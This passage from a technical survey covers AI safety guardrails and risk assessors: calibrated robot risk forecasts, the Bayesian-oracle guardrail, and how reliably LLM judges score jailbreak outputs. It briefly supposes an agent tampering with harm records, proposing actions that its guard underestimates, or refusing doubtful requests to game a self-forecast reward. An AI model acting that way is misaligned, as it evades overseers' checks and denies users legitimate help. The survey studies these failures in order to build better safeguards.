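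A composite predictor also has to classify forecasts that may not look like real images. The network that classifies racing-car images had an F1 of 99.6 on normal images but 63.9 on 500 distorted forecasts. It classified 53% of the unsafe distorted forecasts as safe.

To reduce these errors without new labels, the researchers adjusted the network slightly for each image. They made several altered copies of the image, for example by rotating it or changing its colours, and trained the network to give one confident answer for all of them. This raised F1 on the distorted forecasts to 81.7 and cut the share of unsafe forecasts called safe to 7%. But training a network to be confident could make its probabilities too extreme, and the researchers measured only how the method affected the predicted labels, not the probabilities.

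### Bounds on the remaining error

Mao and colleagues also used a conformal method to calculate an upper bound on how far the corrected probabilities could be from the observed frequencies. They sorted the cases into bins by score, drew many random samples from each bin, and recorded the gap between the average score and the share of safe cases in each sample. With 99 samples and a target of 95%, the bound is the 95th-smallest gap.

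The average bound was 0.092 for the racing car, 0.041 for the cart pole and 0.063 for the donkey car. A racing-car forecast of 0.80 therefore becomes a range of about 0.71 to 0.89. On test data, the actual error fell within the bounds 96% to 99% of the time.

The bound applies to the average of each bin, so errors in opposite directions can still cancel within a bin. Like other conformal guarantees, it may not hold when the data changes, for example on a new track.

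The method is also limited to dangers a camera can detect, which rules out hidden stresses in an aircraft's structure, for example. And because the training data comes from one controller, the method predicts what will happen if that controller keeps driving. It can't predict whether braking would be safer than steering.

### Estimating the risk of each possible action

To compare actions, an assessor needs the proposed action as an input. Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, describe a design of this kind from a robotics company, which they tested in simulation. At each decision, the robot's software does the following:

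1. It proposes 8 or 16 short sequences of movements.
2. For each sequence, a neural network predicts a compressed version of what the camera will show 0.5, 1 and 2 seconds later.
3. From these forecasts, a second network estimates progress on the task and the probabilities of a collision, of getting stuck and of failing. The software also calculates a number u for how uncertain the forecast is.
4. The software combines these numbers into a cost.
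5. A separate program, the shield, removes any sequence that breaks fixed rules, such as limits on joint movement or the distance needed to stop.
6. The robot carries out the start of the cheapest remaining sequence, and the process begins again.

The cost of sequence a is

J = −λ_p p_prog + λ_c p_coll + λ_s p_stuck + λ_f p_fail + λ_u u + λ_ctrl c(a)

The p terms are the estimates from step 3, c(a) penalises jerky or strenuous movement, and each λ (lambda) is a weight. The uncertainty u rises when several versions of the network give different collision risks or different forecasts.

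Zhong and colleagues weight collision risk by λ_c = 0.5 and uncertainty by λ_u = 0.3. Suppose sequence A has a collision risk of 0.10 and an uncertainty of 0.30, while B has a risk of 0.20 and an uncertainty of 0.02. If they are otherwise equal, these terms add 0.140 to A's cost and 0.106 to B's, so the robot picks B because its lower uncertainty outweighs its higher estimated risk.

The network's training penalty included a term for calibration. Adding this term lowered the ECE of the collision risks from 0.14 to 0.04 and barely changed the AUROC, which went from 0.87 to 0.88. Leaving out the proposed action lowered the AUROC to 0.84.

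The published miss rates are harder to interpret. Zhong and colleagues say they set each method's threshold to catch 90% of collisions on separate data, and that their full model then missed 14% of collisions in the test data. But they also report that random scores missed 88%, when random scores with a threshold set that way should have missed only about 10%.

They then ran each version of the system for 600 simulated episodes:

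| Version | Tasks completed | Episodes with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| No screening | 54% | 18% |
| Shield only | 55% | 4% |
| Predicted risks only | 59% | 9% |
| Both | 62% | 3% |

Using the predicted risks alone halved the collision rate, but the shield, which has no learned parts, reduced it much further. Adding the predictions to the shield mainly helped the robot finish its tasks. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the difference between 59% and 62% could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.29). *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) reports that relying more on predictions doesn't steadily improve safety for language model agents either.

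Choosing between actions also creates a calibration problem that ordinary tests can miss. Suppose all 16 sequences have a true collision risk of 10%, and the estimates are a little too high for some and too low for others. The robot will tend to pick a sequence whose estimate is too low. The estimates can therefore be calibrated across all the sequences and still understate the risk of the ones the robot carries out. The uncertainty term should reduce this effect, but only where the network's versions disagree. If the versions all learned the same mistake from the same data, u will be low even though the estimate is wrong.

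### The Bayesian oracle

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose handling disagreement more cautiously, by using the highest risk estimate. They consider several theories of the world that are all consistent with the evidence, one of which is right. Averaging the theories' risk estimates could understate the risk if most of the theories put it too low. The highest estimate can't be lower than the right one, so it is a safe upper limit.

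Some theories are far less plausible than others, so the method weights them by the evidence. Each theory τ (tau) starts with a prior probability P(τ). After data D, its posterior probability is

P(τ | D) ∝ P(τ) × P(D | τ)

A theory gains weight when it assigned a high probability to what was then observed. Each theory τ also gives a probability of harm, P(H = 1 | x, τ, D), where x is the situation together with a proposed action. The guardrail rejects the action if a pessimistic but plausible theory puts this probability above a threshold.

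The guarantees hold only if the true theory is among those considered and has a prior above zero. The set of theories can be infinite but must be countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Someone also has to define harm, and the software has to calculate the posteriors correctly.

**Independent data.** In the simpler case, the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and no two theories make identical predictions. The guardrail then uses the theory with the largest product

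P(τ | D) × P(H = 1 | x, τ, D)

With enough data, the harm probability under this theory is at least as high as the true one, because the true theory eventually has the largest posterior. After that, another theory can have a larger product of posterior and harm probability only if its harm probability is higher. The theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough.

An agent's observations are rarely independent, because what it sees depends on what it did before. The true theory may then never become the most probable. For example, suppose the true theory and a rival start at 50% each. The true theory gives the first observation a probability of 10%, the rival gives it 100%, and the two make the same predictions from then on. The true theory drops to about 9% after the first observation and stays there.

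But the true theory is unlikely to lose nearly all its weight. With probability at least 1 − δ (delta), its posterior never falls below δ times its prior. The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α (alpha) of the combined posterior of itself and all the theories ranked above it. It then uses the highest harm probability among the theories it keeps. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ, this figure is an upper limit on the true probability of harm at every step.

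### An example with two theories

Suppose a robot is planning a fast turn on a floor that is either dry or wet, with prior probabilities of 80% and 20%. Its wheels slip on 10% of steps if the floor is dry and 30% if it is wet. The turn has a 1% chance of causing harm on a dry floor and a 40% chance on a wet one. The table shows what happens as the robot moves without slipping, with α = 0.01.

| Steps without a slip | Posterior for "wet" | Average risk | Limit, independent data | Limit, general case |
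|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 8.8% | 40% | 40% |
| 5 | 6.6% | 3.6% | 40% | 40% |
| 10 | 2.0% | 1.8% | 1% | 40% |
| 20 | 0.2% | 1.1% | 1% | 1% |

With a threshold of 5%, a guardrail that used the average would allow the turn after five steps, while both pessimistic rules would still reject it. After ten steps, the products are 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0098 for dry and 0.02 × 0.40 = 0.008 for wet, so the independent-data rule switches to the dry theory, and its limit falls below the average risk. The switch would be a mistake if the floor were wet, and ten steps without a slip happen about 3% of the time on a wet floor.

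The general rule keeps the wet theory for longer. Because α is 5% of that theory's prior, the chance of ever wrongly dropping it is at most 5%. But a robot on a dry floor has to wait longer before it can turn.

### What the oracle did in an experiment

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated gambling machine with ten levers. An agent tries to win large rewards over 25 steps, but the machine explodes if a reward is too large. There are 1,024 possible rules for how the levers pay, and the agent learns about them from the rewards it gets.

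With a small α, the general rule rejected almost every action, so both explosions and reward were low. With α near 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed much like a guardrail that used the average risk, sometimes with more explosions and less reward. Although its assumptions didn't hold here, the independent-data rule was about as cautious as the general rule with a small α.

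The number of theories partly explains the excessive caution. If each of the 1,024 theories has the same prior, a 90% guarantee requires α to be below 0.1/1,024, or about 0.0001. The guardrail then has to take account of theories that the evidence has almost ruled out. A realistic model of the world would have vastly more theories and would require an even smaller α.

Risk also adds up over the steps, as false alarms do. One guardrail in the experiment used the true theory but still allowed frequent explosions with a threshold of 10%. If every action has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one over 25 steps is about 93%. Even a limit of 1% per step would allow a 22% chance.

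### Obstacles to building one

The software could calculate all 1,024 posteriors in the experiment, but nobody can list every theory of the real world. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues suggest training a neural network to estimate the posteriors and to search for cautious theories, perhaps using partial explanations. The guarantee assumes the posteriors are correct, but a network will make errors in estimating them. The agent might also learn to propose actions whose risk the network underestimates.

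The true theory may also be missing from those considered. Suppose a coin is fair, but the only theories considered are that it lands heads 70% or 30% of the time. The posterior will keep swinging between near-certainty in one wrong theory and near-certainty in the other. If only one of them predicted harm, the guardrail would alternate between rejecting an action and allowing it.

Another problem is that the system learns about harm from records, which an agent could tamper with. The theories "this causes harm" and "this causes someone to record harm" fit the data equally well as long as the records are accurate. After tampering, the data fit the second theory better. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues suggest treating tampering itself as harm, so that a guardrail that keeps both theories can block the first attempt to tamper.

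### Work since 2025

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI", a system that would predict and explain without pursuing goals of its own. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that another system's action leads to harm and reject the action if that probability exceeds a threshold. LawZero, the research organisation where Bengio and several co-authors work, presents the guardrail as one of Scientist AI's main uses.

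Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, develop the theory further. Their predictor approximates the posterior average over theories, so it doesn't look for the most pessimistic plausible one. The guardrail compares the risk of releasing an output with the risk of withholding it:

Δ = logit P(H | release) − logit P(H | withhold)

The logit of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)). The guardrail withholds the output if Δ reaches a threshold. Δ measures relative risk, so an output that raises the chance of harm from 1% to 2% has about the same Δ (0.7) as one that raises it from one in a million to two in a million. The rule also assumes that withholding is safe, which is not true for a car halfway round a bend. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues note that agents need a cautious default action instead.

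They also deal with predictions that change the outcome being predicted. Suppose drivers slow down when they see a crash warning, so that a warning of probability q lowers the actual risk to 0.8 − 0.6q. A warning of 0.8 would then be far too high, because it would lower the risk to 0.32. The only accurate warning is 0.5, because 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. Their design looks for forecasts that stay correct after people have reacted to them. A situation can have several such forecasts or none.

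According to the paper's main theorem, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that hides danger in a coordinated way, but this result depends on two quantities that nobody can calculate directly. The theorem doesn't cover errors caused by too little data or computing power, which were the 2024 paper's main concern. It also leaves open how to handle risk that adds up over many steps. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues give the example of a chatbot whose replies each seem acceptable but gradually harm a user's mental health. They assume that an ideal predictor's guardrail would keep the total risk low, and say that developers would have to check this for each system.

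## Can the safety labels be trusted?

Calibration compares an assessor's scores with labels. Most safety labels now come from AI judges, because having people read every reply is too slow and expensive. These judges agree with people about 94% of the time in some tests but do little better than chance in others, depending largely on what they were reading and what counted as harm.

An assessor can be perfectly calibrated against a judge's labels and still be wrong about harm. Suppose a judge wrongly flags every reply that mentions a dose of medicine as unsafe, and a chatbot mentions doses in 30% of its replies to health questions. An assessor that gives every health question a risk score of 0.30 is then perfectly calibrated on those questions, even if all the replies are harmless. A reliability diagram drawn from the same labels wouldn't reveal the judge's mistake.

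### Judging the output of jailbreaks

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families on 100 harmful requests, using five methods of attack. A judge called StrongREJECT scored the outputs. People then rated 6,642 of the outputs it had flagged, from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and ratings of 3 or more counted as harmful.

By this standard, only about 22% of the flagged outputs were harmful. (The paper attaches its two percentages to the wrong counts, but only this reading fits its report that higher ratings were rarer.) The researchers then ran four other judges, including Llama Guard 3, on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, where guessing would be right half the time. The paper gives the judges' average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another. A better threshold wouldn't have helped much, because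 one judge's AUROC on outputs from Llama-3.1-8B ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack.

The researchers blame three differences between these outputs and the ones developers normally use to test judges. Attacks can produce garbled text, each model has its own way of writing, and some topics, such as subtle propaganda, are harder to judge. These effects combine unpredictably. When the researchers repeated the harmful requests without disguising them, one judge correctly classified 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's outputs and 58% of those from the larger Gemma model.

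Such errors can change which attack looks most dangerous. Researchers usually count an attack as successful if the judge flags any of its outputs, and an attack called Best-of-N tries up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of each request. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless output in 1,000 would produce about ten false flags for a request that the model refused every time. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of any attack, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged outputs that people had called harmful. This corrects for false flags but not for harmful outputs that StrongREJECT missed, because nobody labelled the outputs it didn't flag.

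Having several judges vote doesn't solve the problem, because they tend to make the same mistakes. One judge was right in 59% of all cases but in only 30% of the cases that the other three got wrong. It worked better to count an attack as successful only when several outputs for the same request were flagged.

### How judges can also agree with people 94% of the time

*When Safety Speaks a Language* (Upadhyaya and Sikdar, 2026) used a majority vote of three general-purpose models to label chatbots' replies in eight languages. In each language, the researchers checked the models' labels against human labels for 100 replies the models had judged harmful and 100 they had judged harmless. Agreement averaged about 94%.

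Part of the gap comes from which outputs people checked. Most attacks fail, and a plain refusal is easy to judge. A judge that correctly labels 900 out of 900 refusals and 55 out of 100 harder outputs has an overall accuracy of 95.5%, even though it does little better than chance on the outputs that matter. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out nearly all the easy cases by having people label only flagged outputs.

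That can explain only part of the gap. Even if every disagreement in Upadhyaya and Sikdar's sample concerned a flagged reply, people would still have called about 88% of the flagged replies harmful, compared with 22% in the jailbreak study. The rest of the gap probably comes from the attacks, the huge number of attempts and the choice of judges. Upadhyaya and Sikdar mostly used indirect or ethically ambiguous questions about technology, without jailbreak attacks, and their judges were larger than the guard models in the other study.

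Smaller checks also suggest that judges are reliable on ordinary outputs. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), two judges' harm scores for 80 samples correlated slightly better with people's scores than people's scores did with each other. In *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026), three annotators rechecked 76 replies that a judge had labelled unsafe and 76 that it had labelled safe. Each annotator called between 5 and 15 of the "unsafe" replies safe, but at most 3 of the "safe" replies unsafe. An assessor trained on that judge's labels would therefore learn to overstate the risk.

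The studies also define harm differently. Suppose a chatbot agrees to write malware and produces code that doesn't run. The annotators for *A Coin Flip for Safety* were instructed to rate compliance, so they could count this as harmful. *HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) counts a reply as harmful only if it is unsafe, relevant to the request and useful. It found that judges tend to overrate the harm of replies that agree to a harmful request but contain nothing useful, even when instructed to treat them as harmless. Developers therefore have to decide whether an assessor should predict a chatbot's compliance with harmful requests or the danger of its replies.

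### Judges that keep to their own definition of safety

A company's policy may differ from the rules a judge learned in training. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested whether 13 judges would follow a changed policy when labelling users' requests. One policy allowed any mention of self-harm and banned any mention of sexual content. Another banned any mention of a sensitive topic, so even a question about where to find help with self-harm would count as unsafe.

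On prompts in four languages, the new policies should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts, but the judges changed only about 5%. When scored against the original policy, the judges were about as accurate without seeing it as with it. High agreement with people on a standard test is therefore weak evidence that a judge is applying the written policy, because the test's policy may match what the judge learned in training.

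The judges seemed able to follow the new rules. When Alloula and colleagues removed all mention of safety and asked for "class 1" or "class 2" under the same definitions, the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts as when safety was mentioned. Most could also apply an absurd policy under which only ball sports were unsafe, but some, including the Claude models, wrongly flagged 15% to 45% of the dangerous texts that this policy allowed.

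Judges made better use of new facts than of new rules. For 194 English prompts containing slang or events from after July 2024, adding a short explanation raised the judges' average F1 by 0.06. Explaining regional terms in the other four languages did not consistently help, probably because the judges could already interpret most of them. An operator can therefore expect a judge to use a new drug nickname explained in its instructions, but should check that it will apply a new rule about drugs.

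### Verdicts that change with the wording

A judge should give the same verdict when a policy is reworded without changing its meaning. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) tested this on records of AI agents at work. A language model rewrote the policy, and three people checked that each rewrite kept the same rules, exceptions and burden of proof. Judges can also change their verdicts when the prompt stays the same, so Weng and colleagues reran the original prompt three times and subtracted this background rate of verdict changes.

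Moving exceptions from the middle of the policy to a section at the front had the largest effect. Beyond the background rate, it changed 9.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's verdicts, 6.6% of Gemini-3-Flash's and 6.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. Across the four smaller models in the study, 18% to 43% of changed verdicts came from rewrites that kept the policy's meaning and concerned cases that human annotators had found clear.

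The rewrites hardly affected GPT-5.4-mini, but its verdicts differed in 6.8% of comparisons between identical prompts, even at temperature zero. A larger model, GPT-5.6-sol, also changed no more verdicts after a rewrite than after a rerun. Weng and colleagues still rate it "fragile" because 31% of its changed verdicts concerned clear cases. Most of those changes are presumably random variation rather than an effect of the wording.

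When Weng and colleagues replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, the judges changed 32% to 71% of their verdicts, nearly all from unsafe to safe. This seems to conflict with Alloula and colleagues' finding that judges' verdicts changed little when the policy changed. One likely reason is that the lenient policy only allowed more risk of the kinds the judges already recognised, while the policies in the other study changed which topics counted as risky. The tasks also differed, and borderline cases were deliberately common in the agent records.

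The layout of the text being judged may also affect judges' accuracy. In Dev, Sloan and colleagues' *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), four judges made more mistakes on two benchmarks after changes to spacing and indentation than after other rewrites, but each test used only ten items.

### Where judges disagree most

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) compared the safety verdicts of six LLM judges. In English, pairs of judges gave the same verdict 74% of the time on replies to requests for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for automated decisions about people. They agreed 92% of the time on replies to requests about violence, extremism, self-harm and crime.

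The 74% agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because judges can agree often without telling one reply from another. If five judges labelled every reply safe and the sixth labelled every reply unsafe, 10 of the 15 pairs of judges, or 67%, would always agree. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. It is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was −0.04 for regulated advice and decisions, and 0.60 for violence and the other overt harms.

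One judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, labelled most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a chatbot shouldn't give such advice at all. The judges were therefore applying different standards. Averaging their verdicts wouldn't show which standard was right, and the study had no human labels to settle that question.

Consistency doesn't prove that a judge is accurate either. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues translated the advice into five languages, Haiku's verdicts matched in 80% of comparisons. GPT-4o-mini's verdicts matched every time, apparently because it gave every reply the same label.

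Agreement can be low for overt harms as well if the judges have different designs. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) compared seven judges on attack data and found a chance-corrected agreement of only about 0.23. It built a cleaner training set by keeping only cases that all seven judges labelled safe or at least five labelled harmful. An assessor trained this way learns from more reliable labels, but it sees few borderline cases, and a test set filtered the same way would make it look better than it is.

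### Correcting an estimated failure rate

As with rare policy violations, developers can correct a judge's estimate of a failure rate by using its detection rate, t, and its false-positive rate, f. If θ (theta) is the true failure rate, the observed rate is

observed = θt + (1 − θ)f

Solving for θ gives

θ = (observed − f) / (t − f)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for using an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is.

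Suppose a judge flags 800 of 10,000 replies, or 8%. To measure its errors, people find 20 unsafe replies and 200 safe ones. The judge flags 17 of the unsafe replies (85%) and 8 of the safe ones (4%). The corrected failure rate is (0.08 − 0.04) / (0.85 − 0.04), or about 4.9%.

The corrected failure rate is much less certain than it looks. The judge wrongly flagged 8 of 200 safe replies, so its true false-positive rate could reasonably be anywhere from about 2% to 7.7%. The corrected failure rate would be 7.2% if the false-positive rate were about 2%, and 0.4% if it were 7.7%. Labelling another million replies with the same judge wouldn't narrow this range.

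The denominator, t − f, measures how informative the judge is. When the judge is weak, t − f is small, and dividing by it magnifies any error in the numerator, which makes the correction unstable. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that it is also risky to correct one model's results using judge error rates measured on another model's replies. Suppose chatbot A fails 5% of the time and chatbot B 3%, and the judge's false-positive rate is 4% for A but 8% for B. The judge flags about 10.3% of B's replies. Correcting this with A's error rates gives B an estimated failure rate of 7.8%, which makes it look less safe than A.

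Fiedler found a reversal of this kind in real data, though for correct answers rather than safe ones. On biology questions, one judge's t − f was 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B. A company that changes its chatbot should therefore measure the judge's errors again.

An alternative called prediction-powered inference starts with the unsafe rate from human labels and uses the judge only to adjust it. Suppose people find that 6% of a random sample of replies are unsafe, while the judge flags 9% of that sample and 8% of all replies. The sample was probably slightly riskier than average, so the method lowers the 6% slightly. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares several such estimators. In Fiedler's simulations, prediction-powered inference performed better than the Rogan–Gladen formula when the judge was weak.

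### When the error rates are uncertain

The formula treats the measured error rates as exact. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, instead estimate θ, t and f together, using a small random sample with both human and judge labels and a much larger one with only judge labels. Their method looks for the values that make all the observed counts most probable, by maximising

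n₁₁ log(θt) + n₁₀ log(θ(1 − t)) + n₀₁ log((1 − θ)f) + n₀₀ log((1 − θ)(1 − f)) + m₁ log(r) + m₀ log(1 − r)

Here r = θt + (1 − θ)f is the chance that the judge flags a reply. The first digit in each n's subscript is the human label and the second is the judge's, so n₀₁ is the number of safe replies that the judge flagged. m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of flagged and unflagged replies in the large sample.

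With few human labels, the best-fitting values may include implausible error rates. Shen and colleagues therefore restrict t and f to ranges calculated from the human-labelled cases, normally 75% credible intervals. For example, if 8 of 200 safe replies were falsely flagged, f would have to be between about 3% and 6%. More human labels give narrower ranges.

The restriction makes the estimate steadier but biases it if the true error rate is outside the range. Shen and colleagues prove that no amount of data removes this bias in a simplified version of the method with fixed error rates. Their results also imply that, at a failure rate of 5%, a small error in f shifts the estimate 19 times as far as an equal error in t.

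On replies from a small chatbot, Alpaca-7B, the method reduced the average squared error by about 9% compared with the best existing methods. A version that estimates the judge's error rates separately for different levels of its confidence reduced it by more than 30% when human labels were scarce. These reductions shrink the typical error by roughly 5% and 16%, so the method gives slightly more accurate estimates from the same human labels but doesn't replace them.

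None of these methods shows which individual labels are wrong, and an assessor learns from individual labels. Developers can convert the assessor's scores with the formula for θ if the judge's error rates are the same for every kind of case. A judge that misses 15% of unsafe replies of every kind would never have more than an 85% chance of flagging a reply. So if the assessor gives some requests a score of 0.95 and the judge flags 95% of the replies to them, the judge's error rates must vary. Developers should then have people relabel a sample of cases from across the range of scores, and recalibrate the assessor on those labels.

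### When people disagree

Human labels are imperfect too. At least three annotators labelled each conversation in *Aegis2.0* (2025), a dataset for training guard models, and they agreed about 74% of the time. Some disagreements are simple mistakes. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) had people relabel part of another guard dataset, and a classifier's F1 rose from 0.800 to 0.811, but the annotators still differed on borderline cases.

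Annotators can disagree even when they all read carefully. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), qualified psychiatrists did not reliably agree on whether chatbots' replies about mental health were appropriate, because they worked from different clinical principles. The paper also cites earlier research in which annotators' demographics predicted their safety ratings.

Suppose 60 of 100 annotators call a reply unsafe. A majority vote labels the reply 1 (unsafe), just as a unanimous vote would, so an assessor gets its best score by predicting 1. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (2022) argues that the prediction should instead be compared with the full spread of human judgements, which would make 0.6 the right answer. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) raises the same objection to temperature scaling, which normally treats one label per case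 as certainly correct.

Developers can keep the disagreement by training on soft labels, such as 0.6 in this case, as *Crowd-Calibrator* (2024) does for hate speech. Training on each annotator's vote as a separate example has the same effect under the logarithmic score. Precise soft labels are expensive because they need many annotators per item. With only three annotators, a soft label can only be 0, a third, two thirds or 1, and its standard error can be as high as 29 percentage points. One dataset that researchers use to study disagreement has 100 judgements per item.

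Soft labels also give a risk score two possible meanings. A score of 0.3 could mean that a chatbot has a 30% chance of giving a reply that everyone would call unsafe, or that it is certain to give a reply that 30% of people would call unsafe. An operator might block the request in the first case and allow it in the second. To tell the two cases apart, the assessor needs two outputs, one for how the chatbot is likely to reply and one for how many people would call that reply unsafe.

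An operator with a written policy can avoid some of this by naming the reviewers whose decision is final. The score is then the probability that those reviewers would find a violation, and developers can test it against the reviewers' decisions. But the reviewers can still be wrong, and the operator still has to choose them. If half of a panel of psychiatrists would reject a reply on principle and the other half would approve it, a score of 0.5 describes the panel accurately but matches neither group's standard of care.

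## Should an assessor be separate from the system it judges?

Even with sound labels, developers have to decide how much the assessor should rely on the subject system. In several tests, predictors that used the subject's probabilities or internal activity did better than separate models that saw only text. But a separate assessor can run before the subject does, can learn from other systems, and is more likely to be right where the subject is wrong.

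| Design | What it uses | What has to run first |
|---|---|---|
| External model | The text, and perhaps records of past results | Nothing, if it judges only the request |
| Predictor on internal states | The numbers the subject computes | The subject, at least while it reads the request |
| Self-assessment | The conversation and the subject's own abilities | The subject |

### Do the two systems fail on the same requests?

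An assessor protects users only if it catches the requests on which the subject fails. The share of requests that end in harm is

P(harm) = P(subject fails) × P(assessor misses | subject fails)

The last factor can be far higher than the assessor's average miss rate. Suppose 100 of 1,000 malicious requests are disguised. A chatbot refuses all the plain requests but complies with half of the disguised ones. A guard from another company catches all the plain requests but misses half of the disguised ones. Each system fails on 5% of the requests. If their errors were unrelated, both would fail on about 2.5 requests in 1,000. But all the errors are among the disguised requests, so both fail on about 25, even if the two systems' errors are unrelated within that group.

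In general, if s(x) is the chance that the subject fails on request x and a(x) is the chance that the assessor misses it, the average chance that both happen is

𝔼[s(x)a(x)] = 𝔼[s(x)] × 𝔼[a(x)] + Cov(s, a)

The covariance is positive when the same requests tend to be hard for both models, and using a model from a different company doesn't make it zero. The judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* tended to make the same mistakes. The two models may also be closely related. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes classifiers that are prompted or fine-tuned versions of Claude.

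In *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) accept that systems built from diverse parts are generally more reliable, but write that it is difficult to demonstrate that diversity helps in a particular case and to estimate by how much. An operator can get a rough estimate by collecting requests on which the chatbot has failed and counting how many the assessor misses.

When a model judges itself, its errors as assessor are especially likely to coincide with its errors as the system being judged. O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, points out that a prompt that gets a model to cooperate may also sway the model's review of the conversation. A small moderation model that reads the conversation also reads the attack, so O'Shei's description of such models as isolated from these prompts seems too generous. But the attacker then needs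 a text that works on two different models.

### Other reasons to keep them apart

The conflict of goals that Zhou and colleagues worry about is easiest to see in training. If developers reward a chatbot both for useful answers and for accurate forecasts of its own success, it can increase the second reward by becoming easier to forecast, for instance by refusing every doubtful request. An external assessor trained on a fixed set of records can't do this, because it has no influence on the behaviour it predicts.

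An external assessor can also use other systems' results, whereas a model's own uncertainty estimates, as Zhou and colleagues point out, apply only to that model. This difference matters most for a new chatbot with few records of its own, which is the case Pacchiardi and colleagues built their shared assessor to handle. Developers can even use an external predictor for a system they haven't built yet, such as a larger version of the current one.

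Finally, an external assessor that judges only the request doesn't need the subject to run at all, which matters most with agents.

### Guards that engineers can check

Safety engineers have a different reason for separation. They can check a simple guard far more thoroughly than the system it protects. Bloomfield and Rushby start from the traditional standard for critical systems such as aircraft controls, which requires near-complete understanding of how a system works and what could go wrong. A neural network can't meet this standard because its behaviour comes from training on examples, nobody can fully analyse a large network, and tests cover only a small fraction of the situations it may meet. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore propose leaving the network unassured and putting a guard around it that engineers can assure.

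The main example is automatic emergency braking. A self-driving car uses neural networks to model the road and chooses its actions based on that model. A guard could check each action against the same model, but if the networks have missed a pedestrian, the guard will too. Emergency braking avoids this by using its own simple sensor, such as radar, and control laws derived from the physics of the vehicle. Engineers can give strong assurance for such a system under narrow conditions, such as forward collisions on highways at less than 80 miles per hour.

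A guard this simple may brake unnecessarily, or so hard that it causes a rear-end collision, and it does nothing about dangers it wasn't designed for. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding a middle layer that uses machine learning. For example, the car's main system might classify an object as a cardboard box and prepare to drive over it. The middle layer, which detects only an unidentified obstacle, could change lanes early enough that the emergency brake never engages. The middle layer doesn't need strong assurance, because its job is to reduce how often the car needs the brake.

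Most of the assessors described so far are not simple guards. A guard model with eight billion parameters is about as hard to analyse as the chatbot it checks, even if it is separate and smaller. The closest to a simple guard is the shield in Zhong, Liu and Wang's robot simulation, which applied fixed rules about joint movement and stopping distance. It prevented more collisions than the learned risk estimates did.

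Such rules are much harder to write for a chatbot, because there is no measure like stopping distance for abuse or dangerous advice. Bloomfield and Rushby say that general-purpose models can have only weak guards, covering broad matters such as ethics and law, partly because nobody knows in advance where people will use the models. They are more hopeful about formal outputs such as program code, which a conventional verifier can sometimes prove correct.

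They also go too far in calling language models "completely unpredictable" on the grounds that these systems have no model of the world. The best assessors predict well whether a language model will answer correctly on familiar tasks, though even those predictions are far less reliable than engineers require a brake to be.

### What a model can tell about its own answers

The main argument against separation is that the system being judged may have better information than an external assessor. In a 2022 study of GPT-3, Zhou and colleagues compared an external assessor's predictions with the model's own confidence in its answers. For the largest model, the self-estimates had a Brier score (average squared error) of 0.096, which was 23% lower than the assessor's 0.125.

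In this comparison, the assessor received only a few facts about each prompt, while GPT-3 processed the whole text. A better external assessor might have matched GPT-3's self-estimates. Those estimates were also available only after GPT-3 had run, whereas the assessor could reject nearly half of the failures beforehand.

The subject has some of its advantage before it writes anything. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2025) recorded the internal activity of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters just after the models had read a question, and trained linear probes on that activity to predict whether the coming answer would be correct. Probes trained on trivia questions also worked on other sets of knowledge questions. This takes less computation than a full run because the subject only has to read the question.

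Models can predict both the quality and the correctness of their writing. *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* reports that language models given only a few examples and no special training predicted an outside judge's scores for their own replies well above chance on three benchmarks.

None of these three studies measured safety. A model that can predict whether it will correctly name the capital of Mongolia could still be poor at predicting whether it will help a criminal.

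### Reading the subject's internal activity

ForeSight, the predictor that reads a chatbot's internal activity just after the first token of its reply, does deal with harm. The difficulty is that the chatbot computes tens of thousands of numbers at that point, and most have little to do with safety. Wang and colleagues reduce them as follows:

1. For each layer of the chatbot, they train a linear classifier to predict harm, with a penalty that pushes it to ignore most of the numbers.
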